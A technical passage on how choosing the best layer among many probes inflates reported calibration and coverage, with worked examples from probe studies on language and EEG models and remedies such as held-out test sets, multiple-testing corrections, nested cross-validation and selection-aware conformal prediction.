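Some probe studies search across layers and report the best probe's score on the same data used to select it. The clearest case involving calibration is the study by Sarfati and colleagues, discussed earlier as an example of clustered data, which tested ten answers to each of 302 questions. Their probes read Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a language model trained to forecast news events, and estimate the probability that its answer will prove correct. The reported probe has an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the confidence the model states in words. It was one of 756 candidates, all scored on the same 3,020 answers.

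### A forecasting probe and its grid

The search covered all 36 layers, seven stretches of text and three types of probe. The shortest stretch ended where the model's written reasoning begins, and the longest ended where that reasoning ends. A mean-pooling probe averages the activations in its stretch, an attention probe takes a weighted average with learned weights, and a covariance probe uses how learned features vary together across tokens.

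Sarfati and colleagues mapped two scores for every candidate. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. They explain in the appendix that they deployed a covariance probe because this type had the highest AUROC, which it reached at layer 21 at the end of the reasoning. In the main text, they also cite the persistent overconfidence of attention probes, which ranked answers about as well. Both reasons are based on test scores. They had also set aside a tenth of the training questions as validation data, which they used to choose among saved versions of each probe.

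The comparison with stated confidence is therefore uneven. The layer search may have made the probe's ECE too low, but selection has not lowered the ECE of stated confidence, which is a single candidate.

### How much of the ECE gap selection could explain

In the worst case, selection alone could explain the low reported ECE. Suppose every candidate was overconfident by 9.3 points in every bin, the same as the stated confidence, and the researchers picked the one with the lowest measured ECE. Suppose also that probabilities are spread evenly and that errors on answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5. By a normal approximation, each candidate's measured ECE has a standard deviation of about 0.016. The best of 756 independent candidates lies 3.16 standard deviations below the average, so its measured ECE would be about 0.045, almost exactly the reported figure.

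More realistic assumptions shrink this a great deal. The correlations in the last two rows are invented, since the study does not report them:

| How the 756 candidates behave | Expected fall in ECE from selection |
|---|---|
| Independent errors, lowest ECE wins | 0.050 |
| Errors correlated at 0.8, lowest ECE wins | 0.023 |
| Errors correlated at 0.8, highest AUROC wins, correlation of 0.3 between errors in AUROC and ECE | 0.007 |

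The last row is closest to what Sarfati and colleagues describe, because they explain their choice of layer by its AUROC. They also report that high AUROC is concentrated smoothly in layers 18 to 24, and that the region with good Brier scores mirrors the one with high AUROC. Luck would be a more likely explanation for layer 21's result if its neighbours had performed poorly. However, the smooth pattern is weaker evidence against luck than it looks, because neighbouring layers share chance errors as well as real quality, and the maps do not show ECE.

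The choice of probe type is harder to assess because it was based partly on calibration. Luck probably played a small role in it, since there were only three types and the difference between them was described as consistent.

Sampling noise, by contrast, raises the measured ECE. With ten bins, a perfectly calibrated probe would have a measured ECE of about 0.018 on 3,020 independent answers, and about 0.042 if answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5 and fall in the same bin. The reported ECE of 0.044 could therefore come from a perfectly calibrated probe. Sarfati and colleagues give no interval for it, although they resample whole questions for other results.

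Better evidence comes from two sets of questions outside the grid. On sports questions, the probe's ECE was 0.064, against 0.089 for stated confidence. On questions from Al Jazeera's news coverage, it was 0.140 against 0.178. The probe's advantage was therefore 0.025 and 0.038, down from 0.049, which could reflect selection, the change of topic, or the lack of retrieved articles in many of these prompts. These results are fairly good evidence that the probe is better calibrated than stated confidence, but 0.044 is a poor guide to its ECE on new kinds of question.

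### Layers chosen on validation data

In the same paper, Sarfati and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other language models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. This time they chose the layer and probe type on 1,930 validation answers and kept 2,960 test answers for the final scores. The probes' ECEs were 0.054 and 0.102, compared with 0.287 and 0.255 for stated confidence. These gaps are several times larger than the one on the forecasting model, so a probe can beat stated confidence by a wide margin even when it isn't selected on the test set.

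For GLM-4.5-Air, the paper also lists the best ECE on the test set, 0.097 for a linear probe at layer 24. Choosing that probe after seeing the test scores would have improved the reported ECE by only 0.005. For GLM-4.7-Flash, it lists the best AUROC instead, 0.790 against 0.768 for the reported probe. These are single comparisons, and the better-scoring probes may really be better, but the 0.005 difference at least shows directly how much choosing a probe by its test score could change the reported ECE.

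A probe whose layer was chosen on validation data can still do worse than stated confidence. In an experiment on competition mathematics, with 580 answers to 145 problems, one probe had an ECE of 0.143, while recalibrated stated confidence had 0.125. *Calibrating LLM Judges* also chose its layers on validation data and had mixed results. On judgments of correctness, its probes had ECEs of 0.018 to 0.075 across six models, compared with 0.074 to 0.213 for stated confidence. On RewardBench, an easier benchmark absent from training, the probes were worse than stated confidence for all six models. A change in the population can easily introduce more error than choosing layers on validation data removes.

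### Measured inflation in accuracy and ranking

Other studies have compared selecting a layer on the test set with less biased ways of choosing one. They reported accuracy or AUROC, and none measured the inflation of coverage or ECE.

The largest effects come from models of electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, probed every internal stage of five public models and one of their own on three datasets. They also probed an untrained copy of each model, with random weights, on the same datasets, which gave 36 cases. In each case, they took the highest test score over all stages and subtracted the test score of the stage that validation data would have picked. The difference averaged 0.034, with a maximum of 0.191.

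Choosing the stage by test score changed the conclusion in nine of the 36 cases. In those nine, an intermediate stage appeared to beat the model's output stage, but the stage picked on validation data scored more than 0.01 below the output. For the model LuMamba, on recordings from people with and without Alzheimer's disease, an apparent advantage of 0.006 became a deficit of 0.139. In eleven cases, an intermediate stage kept a real advantage.

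The difference that Jeon and colleagues measured is not quite selection inflation. Let $a$ be the stage with the highest test score and $v$ the stage picked on validation data. Write $M$ for a stage's measured test score and $Q$ for its true score. The test data played no part in choosing $v$, so $M_v$ equals $Q_v$ on average, and

$$E[M_a - M_v] = \underbrace{E[M_a - Q_a]}_{\text{selection inflation}} + \underbrace{E[Q_a - Q_v]}_{\text{difference in true quality}}.$$

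If the validation and test sets are similar and the same size, the stages selected on each are equally good on average, and the second term vanishes. If the validation set is smaller, the stage selected on it tends to be worse, and the measured difference overstates the inflation. This is likely for one of the three datasets, which had 520 validation windows and 2,600 test windows. The difference can never be negative, so only its size is informative.

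Picking the best layer has inflated scores much less in language models. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read properties such as a word's last letter from 16 models, testing 12 layers per model. They divided the examples for each of eleven tasks, about 800 per task, into three parts. For each part, they picked the layer that did best on the other two. The best score over all layers was higher than the score from this procedure by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task.

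They checked because an earlier version of their analysis probed every fourth layer, which gave larger models more candidates, since larger models tend to have more layers. Selection inflation could then have created a false trend of probes working better on larger models. They decided in advance to restate their earlier results if the inflation exceeded 0.03 and rose clearly with depth, and neither happened. They acknowledge that their procedure still has a leak, because the probes used to choose the layer for one part had been trained partly on that part, so the true inflation could be somewhat larger than they measured.

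Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, used probes to tell factual statements from false ones in three language models. They compared ordinary cross-validation with nested cross-validation, which uses separate data for choosing settings and for the final score. The results differed by at most 0.010 AUROC. The layer with the best score averaged 0.952, while the middle layer, which needs no search, averaged 0.941. Luck in the layer search therefore inflated the best layers' average score by at most 0.011, unless those layers were truly worse than the middle ones.

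Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, also report negligible bias using nested cross-validation, but their figures don't measure the inflation from picking the best layer. Their main text mentions choosing both the layer and the number of dimensions the probe uses, but the detailed protocol searches only the number of dimensions and compares that search with a probe fixed at eight. For one model the nested score was 0.005 lower than the fixed probe's. For the other it was 0.026 higher, presumably because the search found a better setting than eight.

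### Why the estimates differ

The formula for the best of several candidates would predict most of the disagreement. The next table compares the measured differences with those calculated for equally good, independent layers. The calculation assumes independent examples, typical scores for each task, 12 stages for the EEG models (as in Jeon and colleagues' own model), and 32 layers for the last row.

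| Task | Examples scored | Calculated inflation | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG, Alzheimer's disease | 159 | 0.041 | 0.075 on average |
| EEG, imagined movement, four classes | 1,152 | 0.022 | 0.016 on average |
| EEG, imagined movement, two classes | 2,600 | 0.018 | 0.011 on average |
| Letters in words | about 800 | 0.026 | 0.001 to 0.019 |
| Factual or false statements | 4,135 in the smallest dataset | 0.007 | at most 0.010 |

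The Alzheimer's recordings had the fewest examples and produced most of the average EEG effect. They are also the only case where the measured average is far above the calculated one. All 159 test windows came from four people, and every window from one person has the same diagnosis. Errors on those windows are strongly correlated, so the effective sample size may be closer to four than to 159. There were equally few validation windows, and they came from different people, so the choice of layer was unreliable too. In the movement tasks each window has its own label, so clustering matters less.

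Two of the other measured figures are below the calculated values, as is the entire range for letter tasks. This is expected when layers are correlated or differ in quality. With a correlation of 0.8 between layers, for example, the calculated inflation for the letter tasks falls from 0.026 to 0.012. The factual-statement probes had large samples and similar layers. On one dataset, the five best layers of one model were consecutive, and all had AUROCs above 0.93.

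The number of layers explains less, because searching 32 independent layers instead of 12 raises the expected inflation by only about a quarter.

When probes perform about equally well across layers, the choice of layer is unstable but has little effect on performance. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) used the activation at the end of the prompt to predict whether a model's code would pass its tests. Di Cicco split 444 programming tasks at random 50 times and used nested cross-validation to choose among eight layers each time. Layer 30 was chosen in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13, and each of the other layers in at least two. The layers' average cross-validation scores differed by no more than 0.005, and the final AUROC was 0.881. The choice of layer therefore had almost no effect on the score, and the search is weak evidence that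 code correctness is represented at layer 30 in particular.

Di Cicco reports an AUROC of 0.881 ± 0.008, where the margin describes variation between random splits of the same 444 tasks. By a standard approximation, a 95% interval for new tasks would extend about 0.03 either side, so sampling error here is larger than any plausible inflation from choosing among eight similar layers.

None of these numbers converts directly into coverage or ECE. The inflation of coverage depends on how often one layer's interval covers the true value for an example when another layer's interval misses it, which AUROC does not measure. ECE has a noise floor that AUROC lacks, and selection can favour a probe with a lower floor as well as one with a lucky sample. One could measure the inflation of ECE on Sarfati and colleagues' grid by choosing the best of the 756 candidates on a random half of the 302 questions,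 scoring it on the other half, and repeating this with many random splits. Halving the test set would make the inflation somewhat larger than in the full search, but the result would replace the invented correlations in the calculation above.

### A network with random weights

A search can produce apparent findings even in a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Small regions of the salmon's brain seemed to respond because the standard analysis tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests.

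The paper repeats the exercise on BERT, a language model, with random weights. It feeds the model 300 sentences from film reviews and averages each layer's activations over each sentence. Principal component analysis then reduces these averages to the directions in which they vary most. The resulting map has a cell for each layer and component, coloured if the component's correlation with the review's sentiment has a p-value below 0.05. Several cells are coloured, as would be expected by chance.

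With 300 sentences, any correlation beyond about 0.11, positive or negative, is significant at the 0.05 level. A hypothetical map with 12 layers and 20 components has 240 cells, of which about 12 would be coloured if no real correlation existed. For this map, a Bonferroni correction raises the required correlation to about 0.21. According to the paper's caption, its weak correlations would not remain significant after such a correction. Neighbouring layers often have similar components, so a chance correlation at one layer tends to reappear at the next. Without a correction, the coloured cells can therefore form a streak that looks more like a real signal than scattered false positives would.

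In the same demonstration, a simple probe on the random network's activations also predicted sentiment with nontrivial accuracy on sentences held out from training. Correcting for multiple tests would not remove this result, and fresh data would probably confirm it, because a random network still gives different words different activations, and a probe can learn which ones tend to occur in favourable reviews. The information comes from the text, not from anything the network learned. For that reason, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing a trained network with a randomized one as well as with chance.

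Jeon and colleagues' EEG study shows why both checks are necessary. When they chose the stage using validation data, the largest remaining advantage for an intermediate stage was 0.202 AUROC, in their own model. The untrained copy of that model had an advantage of 0.183 on the same task, so most of the effect came from the architecture. However, results from untrained networks also vary. When they built the untrained copies a second time, the scores changed by 0.030 on average and by up to 0.115, so a small difference between a trained network and a single untrained one is weak evidence that training made a difference.

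Coverage distinguishes trained from untrained networks even less well than accuracy does, because conformal intervals have the same coverage guarantee on both. Only the width of the intervals can show whether the trained network represents the latent variable better.

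## Corrections for many tests and for selection

The usual corrections for multiple tests limit how often sound probes fail by chance, but they also let more faulty ones pass. A researcher who wants to show that the best layer's probe is sound therefore needs something else, usually fresh data. The sample sizes below are calculated for independent examples, using the normal approximation unless stated otherwise.

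### Limiting false alarms

To keep the family-wise error rate at 5% over 320 tests under the Bonferroni correction, a probe fails only if its p-value is below 0.00016. This raises $z_\alpha$ from 1.645 to 3.605, and the number of examples needed to tell 90% coverage from 85% rises from 253 to about 764. The increase slows as tests are added, since the number is already 564 with 32 tests. The correction is valid however the tests are correlated.

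Holm's method, published in 1979, gives the same protection and never rejects fewer hypotheses. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with $\alpha/m$, the second with $\alpha/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method, from 1995, controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false rejections among all rejections. It finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th smallest p-value is at most $i\alpha/m$ and rejects the hypotheses with the $i$ smallest p-values.

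Suppose ten probes have p-values of 0.001, 0.0052, 0.006, 0.012, 0.021, 0.09, 0.22, 0.41, 0.63 and 0.88. At 5%, Bonferroni rejects only the first, because its limit is 0.005. Holm rejects three, since 0.0052 is below 0.05/9 and 0.006 is below 0.05/8, but 0.012 is above 0.05/7. Benjamini–Hochberg rejects five, because the fifth value, 0.021, is below 5 × 0.005.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method suits a map of which layers are overconfident, where a few wrong entries do little harm. It also needs fewer examples when faults are common. If half of 320 probes cover 85% and the rest cover 90%, detecting 80% of the faulty ones takes about 334 examples per probe, compared with about 477 if only a tenth are faulty. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation, and such correlation is a reasonable assumption for layers tested on the same texts. A version for arbitrary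 correlation divides every limit by $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1m$, or about 6.3 for 320 tests, which removes most of the advantage.

#### Using the correlation between layers

Bonferroni is wasteful when neighbouring layers hit and miss on the same texts. A maximum-statistic method measures that overlap from the data:

1. For each text, record the hits and misses of all the layers as one row.
2. Subtract each layer's observed coverage from its column, so that every column averages zero.
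3. Draw whole rows with replacement, compute each layer's average divided by its standard error, and keep the most negative value.
4. Repeat a few thousand times. The size of shortfall that only 5% of these extreme values exceed is the critical value for every layer.

Resampling whole rows preserves the correlation between layers. For 32 layers with an equal correlation of 0.8, the critical value is about 2.44, compared with 2.96 for Bonferroni, and the required sample falls from 564 to about 426. The researcher doesn't have to assume a value for the correlation, because the resampled maxima reflect it. If distant layers are less alike, the maxima are larger and the reduction in sample size is smaller. The method needs enough texts, and enough misses per layer, for resampling to approximate the distribution of the standardized averages well. If one text supplies several cases, the row has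 to include all of them.

#### A Bonferroni band for 48 credible intervals

Klausch, Akwiwu and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian accelerated failure time model for interval censored three-state screening outcomes*, used a Bonferroni correction when checking a model of how quickly precancerous cervical lesions develop. They simulated 500 datasets in each of eight settings and counted how often the 95% credible interval for each parameter contained its true value, which gave 48 coverage estimates. After the correction for 48 tests, an estimate had to be below about 90.8% to count as evidence of undercoverage.

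Almost all the estimates were above that line. The exception was one parameter, the spread of the time between the two most advanced lesion grades, which had slight undercoverage in a setting with 2,000 patients and two covariates. Klausch and colleagues concluded that coverage was at the nominal level for most parameters.

The band gives few false alarms, but an estimate above its lower limit is weak evidence of good coverage. If a parameter's true coverage were 92%, the estimate from 500 datasets would fall below the 90.8% limit only about 14% of the time. An uncorrected cutoff of about 92.7% would detect this undercoverage about 72% of the time. Klausch and colleagues also noticed that coverage for the problem parameter seemed slightly low throughout the larger-sample settings. A single test pooling those settings would have had more power to confirm this than separate corrected tests.

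### Why these corrections don't certify the winner

A stricter cutoff makes false passes more common, as the earlier example with 50 candidates showed. With a Bonferroni correction for all 320 probes, a candidate with 85% coverage fails only if it misses at least 38 of 200 examples, so it passes 93% of the time.

Increasing the sample to 764 restores the power for each candidate to 80%, but one faulty candidate in five still passes. If all 320 had 85% coverage, about 64 would pass, and the researcher could choose among them. Holm, Benjamini–Hochberg and maximum-statistic methods have the same limitation, because they control only wrong rejections of sound probes.

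If a researcher reverses the null hypothesis, so that a probe passes only if the data rule out inadequate coverage, the correction controls false passes. Suppose the claim is that coverage is above 85%. If each of 320 reversed tests has an error rate of 0.05/320, the probability that any probe with 85% coverage or less passes is at most 5%. The researcher can then choose among the passing probes by any rule without raising this probability.

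| Number of tests | Examples to detect 85% coverage | Examples to show coverage above 85% when it is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 253 | 283 |
| 10 | 461 | 550 |
| 32 | 564 | 684 |
| 320 | 764 | 949 |

All figures are for 80% power per probe. The first row of the last column also applies to a probe chosen from 32 layers using separate data, because only that probe is then tested.

### Remedies for selection

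#### Separate selection and test sets

The simplest remedy is to split the labelled texts into three parts before any analysis. The researcher trains every probe on the first part, chooses a layer on the second, freezes the probe and measures its coverage once on the third. Because the third part was not used to choose the probe, the observed coverage is an unbiased estimate of that fitted probe's true coverage, regardless of the selection rule or the number of candidates compared.

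The estimate stays unbiased only if the researcher accepts the result. Trying the second-best layer after a failure turns the test set into a selection set. A researcher who plans for two attempts can give each an error rate of 2.5%.

For one latent and 32 layers, the test takes 283 examples, plus those used to select the layer. Correcting 32 reversed tests on shared data takes 684 examples, so splitting the data uses fewer in total if 400 are enough to choose the layer.

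#### Nested cross-validation

When labels are too scarce for a separate test set, nested cross-validation lets every text serve in each role in turn:

1. Divide the texts into five outer folds, keeping all the tokens of a text together.
2. Set one fold aside. Within the other four, use ordinary cross-validation to score every layer, and choose the best.
3. Retrain that layer's probe on all four folds and measure its coverage on the fold set aside.
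4. Repeat for the other outer folds and average the five results.

*Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the number of model fits as $K_o(K_i|\Lambda|+1)$ for $K_o$ outer folds, $K_i$ inner folds and $|\Lambda|$ candidates. Five outer folds, five inner folds and 32 candidate layers require 805 fits per latent, or 8,050 for ten latents. This is practical for linear probes on stored activations but may not be for larger probes.

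The average measures how well the procedure "search 32 layers and keep the best" performs when trained on four-fifths of the data. The five rounds may choose five different layers, so the average doesn't measure the performance of any single layer. Its uncertainty is also hard to estimate. Baygin and colleagues point out that fold scores are correlated because the folds share much of their training data, so the standard deviation of the scores doesn't necessarily measure uncertainty. They add that nested cross-validation has little advantage over a single large, untouched test set if the model is fully specified in advance.

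The cross-validation folds must also be split by the unit the claim is about. In their example, 600 recordings from 30 people provide only 30 independent cases for a claim about new people, and repeating the cross-validation doesn't add any.

#### Simultaneous lower bounds

A third remedy is to compute a lower confidence bound on every candidate's coverage, with the bounds set low enough that they all hold at once with at least 95% probability. The selected candidate's bound is then valid even though the same data were used to select it. With $K$ candidates, it is enough to give each one-sided bound an error rate of $0.05/K$.

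In the running example, 50 candidates each have a true coverage of 85%, and the test has 200 examples. If the best candidate covers 90.5% of them, the ordinary one-sided Wilson lower bound is 86.5%, which is above the true coverage. Correcting for 50 candidates lowers the bound to 82.1%, so the result no longer supports the false claim that coverage exceeds 85%.

The maximum-statistic method can tighten these bounds when layers are correlated. With or without it, $K$ includes abandoned candidates. Using separate test data makes this count unnecessary.

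Sarkar and Kuchibhotla use simultaneous bounds for a different choice, that of the nominal level. They start from the scores that conformal prediction compares with a cutoff, such as absolute errors. For any cutoff $t$, true coverage is the probability that a new score is at most $t$. If $\hat F(t)$ is the share of $n$ calibration scores at or below $t$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

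$$\text{coverage at } t \;\ge\; \hat F(t) - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} \quad\text{for every } t \text{ at once.}$$

With 1,000 calibration examples and $\delta$ = 5%, the margin is 4.3 points. A researcher who sets the cutoff to include at least 94.3% of calibration scores can claim 90% coverage, and can switch to another level after seeing the widths. Replacing $\delta$ with $\delta/32$ extends the guarantee to a choice among 32 layers and raises the margin to 6.0 points. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla mention the alternative of choosing the level on a separate set of examples, which leaves less data for training and calibration.

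#### A bootstrap that repeats the selection

A bootstrap can also account for choosing the best-scoring layer. The researcher resamples whole texts, rescores all 32 layers on each resample and picks the best-scoring layer again. That layer's coverage on the resample, minus its coverage on the original data, estimates the inflation caused by selection. The researcher averages this difference over many resamples and subtracts the average from the reported figure.

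This correction is too small when it matters most. If all the layers are equally good, chance has already spread out their observed coverages, and the bootstrap treats that spread as real. Suppose the errors are independent and normal, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each layer's resampled score then contains two chance errors of equal size, one from the original sample and one from resampling. The winner's total error averages $\sqrt2\,\kappa_K\sigma$, and half of it comes from resampling, so the estimated inflation is

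$$\frac{\sqrt2\,\kappa_K\,\sigma}{2} \approx 0.71\,\kappa_K\,\sigma.$$

The true inflation is $\kappa_K\sigma$. In the running example, the correction would remove 4.0 of the 5.7 points and leave an estimate of 86.7% for a probe with 85% coverage.

Scoring each new winner on the texts left out of its resample, about 37% of the total, avoids the problem because those texts had no influence on the choice. This method is close to repeated random splitting. Like nested cross-validation, it estimates the average coverage of a selection procedure, and the spread between resamples isn't a standard error because the resamples all draw on the same texts.

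#### Comparing the remedies

The next table is for one latent and 32 layers, and for the claim that coverage is above 85% when it is really 90%.

| Remedy | What it estimates | Examples for 80% power | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate test set | Coverage of the chosen probe | 283, plus a selection set | The researcher uses the test set once |
| Simultaneous bounds | A lower limit for every candidate | 684 for both purposes | The count includes every candidate |
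| Nested cross-validation | Average coverage of the search recipe | No simple formula | Selection happens inside each outer fold |
| Bootstrap with left-out texts | Average coverage of the search recipe | No simple formula | Each resample repeats the whole selection |

Researchers who intend to use one particular probe can evaluate it most directly on the separate test set. The two resampling methods are better suited to small datasets, or to papers that recommend the search itself.

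### Conformal prediction after model selection

The remedies so far measure coverage after a selection. Conformal methods can instead account for the selection when constructing the intervals and restore their coverage guarantee. The standard guarantee relies on symmetry between the new case and the calibration cases. Choosing the probe with the narrowest interval breaks this symmetry, because the choice depends on the calibration errors but not on the new case's error.

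#### Including the new case in the choice

Liang and colleagues restore the symmetry with full conformal prediction, which tries out every possible value for the new case. Applied to probes, their method works as follows:

1. Suppose that the new text's latent has some value $y$, and add the text to the calibration set with that label.
2. Choose the probe with the narrowest intervals on the enlarged set.
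3. Keep $y$ if its error under that probe is within the 90% quantile of all the errors in the enlarged set.
4. Repeat for every $y$. The values kept form the prediction set.

For the true $y$, the choice of probe treats every case the same way, so the prediction set contains the latent with probability at least 90%, regardless of the number of probes. The probes must be trained on separate data.

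The procedure can compute intervals of the form "prediction plus or minus $q$" without trying every $y$. With 99 calibration examples, each probe's $q$ is its 90th smallest error. The procedure finds the probe with the smallest $q$, then every other probe whose 89th smallest error is no larger than that $q$. These are the probes that could have been selected if the new case had a small error. The prediction set is the union of all these probes' predictions, each plus or minus the selected probe's $q$. If the selected probe predicts 0.50 with $q$ = 0.08, and two others predict 0.48 and 0.53, the set runs from 0.40 to 0.61 instead of 0.42 to 0.58. The other probes add little width when their predictions are close to the selected probe's.

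The set can draw on several layers, so its coverage doesn't show that any one layer has good coverage. The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets, as in ordinary conformal prediction.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on simulated regression data with 300 inputs, running 5,000 trials per setting. Each candidate used a random tenth of the inputs. With 100 calibration examples and normal noise, the coverage of the narrowest uncorrected interval fell from 89.9% with two candidates to 82.8% with 800. The corrected method had 89.9% coverage with 800 candidates. Its intervals were 5% wider than those of the best single candidate, while the uncorrected ones were 12% narrower. With 200 candidates, uncorrected coverage rose from 81.1% with 50 calibration examples to 89.8% with 600.

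On the protein data mentioned earlier, they compared five methods:

| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowest intervals, no correction | 88.1% | 13.56 |
| New case included in the choice | 89.9% | 14.18 |
| Leave-one-out version | 89.9% | 14.14 |
| Separate data for choosing and calibrating | 90.2% | 14.44 |
| Stricter nominal level based on a worst-case bound | 99.2% | 19.76 |

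The leave-one-out version chooses a model for each calibration case without using that case. Its intervals were usually similar in width to those of the main method, which Liang and colleagues prefer because it is simpler to compute. The worst-case adjustment is of little use for small samples: with 100 calibration examples, it produced infinitely wide intervals even for two candidate models.

Splitting the data widens intervals only slightly when there are enough examples. In the simulations with 200 candidates and normal noise, splitting made intervals 12% wider than the full-conformal method did when there were 50 calibration examples, but only 1% wider when there were 600. A probe study with several hundred spare texts can simply split them.

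#### Choosing a different layer for each text

A researcher might also want the narrowest interval for each text, for instance because early layers do better on short texts and late layers on long ones. Hegazy and colleagues make this safe by adding randomness to the choice, so that it depends only weakly on the interval sizes. They call a rule stable if there is a fixed random choice $S_0$, made without looking at the sizes, such that for any group $O$ of layers

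$$P(\text{rule chooses from } O) \le e^{\eta}\,P(S_0 \in O) + \tau.$$

If every layer's intervals miss with probability at most $\alpha$, an interval chosen by $S_0$ does too. Using the stable rule instead multiplies this probability by at most $e^\eta$ and adds at most $\tau$, so its miss probability is at most $\alpha e^\eta + \tau$.

With 32 layers, $\tau = 0$, $e^\eta = 2$ and a fixed choice that gives every layer the same probability, the selection rule can give no layer a probability above 2/32. The rule with the smallest average interval width therefore picks at random among the 16 layers with the narrowest intervals. A 90% guarantee then requires computing a 95% interval for each layer. Always choosing the layer with the narrowest interval requires $e^\eta = 32$, so each layer needs a 99.7% interval, which is again the Bonferroni correction.

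Stable selection starts with wider intervals, but choosing among them can give narrower intervals than using one model alone. In a toy example by Hegazy and colleagues, the outcome is the absolute value of the input plus noise. One model is right for positive inputs and the other for negative ones. At the same guaranteed coverage, either model alone gave intervals about 30% wider on average than stable selection between them. Choosing among nearly interchangeable layers would not produce this gain.

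The bound can't be improved in general, because the miss probability equals it in the earlier worst case, where the smallest set is always empty. For ordinary probes the bound is often too cautious, so Hegazy and colleagues also propose recalibrating after the selection. The researcher uses one set of examples to determine the rule for choosing a layer, then applies that rule to each case in a separate calibration set. For each case, the researcher records the rank of its error among all of the chosen layer's calibration errors. The 90% conformal quantile of these ranks then replaces the usual fixed rank in setting the cutoff for new cases.

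They compared these methods on synthetic data and on three public datasets (abalone ages, Californian house prices and bicycle hire). They trained each model on a different region of the inputs, which favours choosing a model case by case. With a 90% coverage target, the stable rules covered more than necessary. Liang and colleagues' method and recalibration both covered close to 90%, and recalibration gave the shortest intervals. On the synthetic data, choosing the best average model without correction covered less than 90%.

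### A plan for 32 layers and 10 latents

Suppose a researcher plans to train one type of probe at one token position in each of 32 layers, and every text supplies all ten latents. The researcher wants to determine for which latents the selected probe's 90% intervals are adequate.

1. Fix the smallest fault of interest. Here it is 85% coverage, at which normal intervals are about 12% too narrow. The choice dominates the cost of the study, since a limit of 88% would raise the test set from 700 texts to about 3,700.
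2. Split the texts at random before looking at any results. Use about 2,000 for training (the right number depends on the probe), 400 for selection and 700 for the test.
3. Train all 320 probes, and for each latent choose the layer with the lowest quantile loss on the selection set. A poor choice at this stage gives a worse probe, but it doesn't bias the test.
4. Freeze the ten selected probes and run each on the 700 test texts once.

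Each latent then gets one of three results. The cutoffs come from exact binomial tests with an error rate of 0.5%, which is 5% divided by ten:

| Misses in 700 | Observed coverage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 80 or fewer | 88.6% or more | Adequate: coverage is above 85% |
| 81 to 91 | 87.0% to 88.4% | Undecided |
| 92 or more | 86.9% or less | Too narrow: coverage is below 90% |

A probe's coverage can't be both at least 90% and at most 85%, so only one of the two firm results can be wrong for any latent. The probability of any wrong result among the ten latents is therefore at most 5%, even though they share texts. A probe is found adequate about 90% of the time if its coverage is 90%, and about 35% of the time if its coverage is 88%. A probe with 85% coverage is found too narrow about 92% of the time.

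If all ten probes are sound and their errors are independent, all ten are found adequate only about 37% of the time. A researcher who wants to claim only that all ten are adequate can use the full 5% for each test, provided that they make no claim unless all ten pass. This works because the claim is wrong only if some faulty probe passes. The limit then rises to 89 misses, and ten sound probes all pass about 92% of the time. The researcher has to choose between the two kinds of claim before the test.

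Running the reversed test on all 320 probes, with no separate selection set, would take about 1,120 texts for 90% power. The split uses almost as many, 1,100 for selection and testing together, but it also gives an unbiased coverage estimate and lets the researcher add more layers or probe types during selection without enlarging the test.

Conformal intervals require a separate set of texts to calibrate the chosen probes after selection. With 1,000 calibration texts, coverage varies a little between calibrations, and the chance that a probe is found adequate falls to about 84%. If the test has several cases per text, the researcher has to multiply the number of cases by the design effect. With five answers per text and a correlation of 0.5 between answers on the same text, the design effect is 3, so a test that would need 700 independent cases needs 2,100 answers from 420 texts. The researcher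 also has to replace the binomial cutoffs with a test that accounts for clustering.

The write-up should give:

- the selection rule, the 85% limit and the type of claim, with the date on which the researcher fixed them
- observed coverage, average width and quantile loss for all 320 probes on the selection set, along with any candidates dropped earlier
- the selected layer, misses, confidence interval for coverage and average width on the test set for every latent, including those with an undecided or failed result
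- the number of independent texts in each set, as well as the number of tokens or answers
- any probe that the researcher changed after seeing test results, with its coverage on new texts
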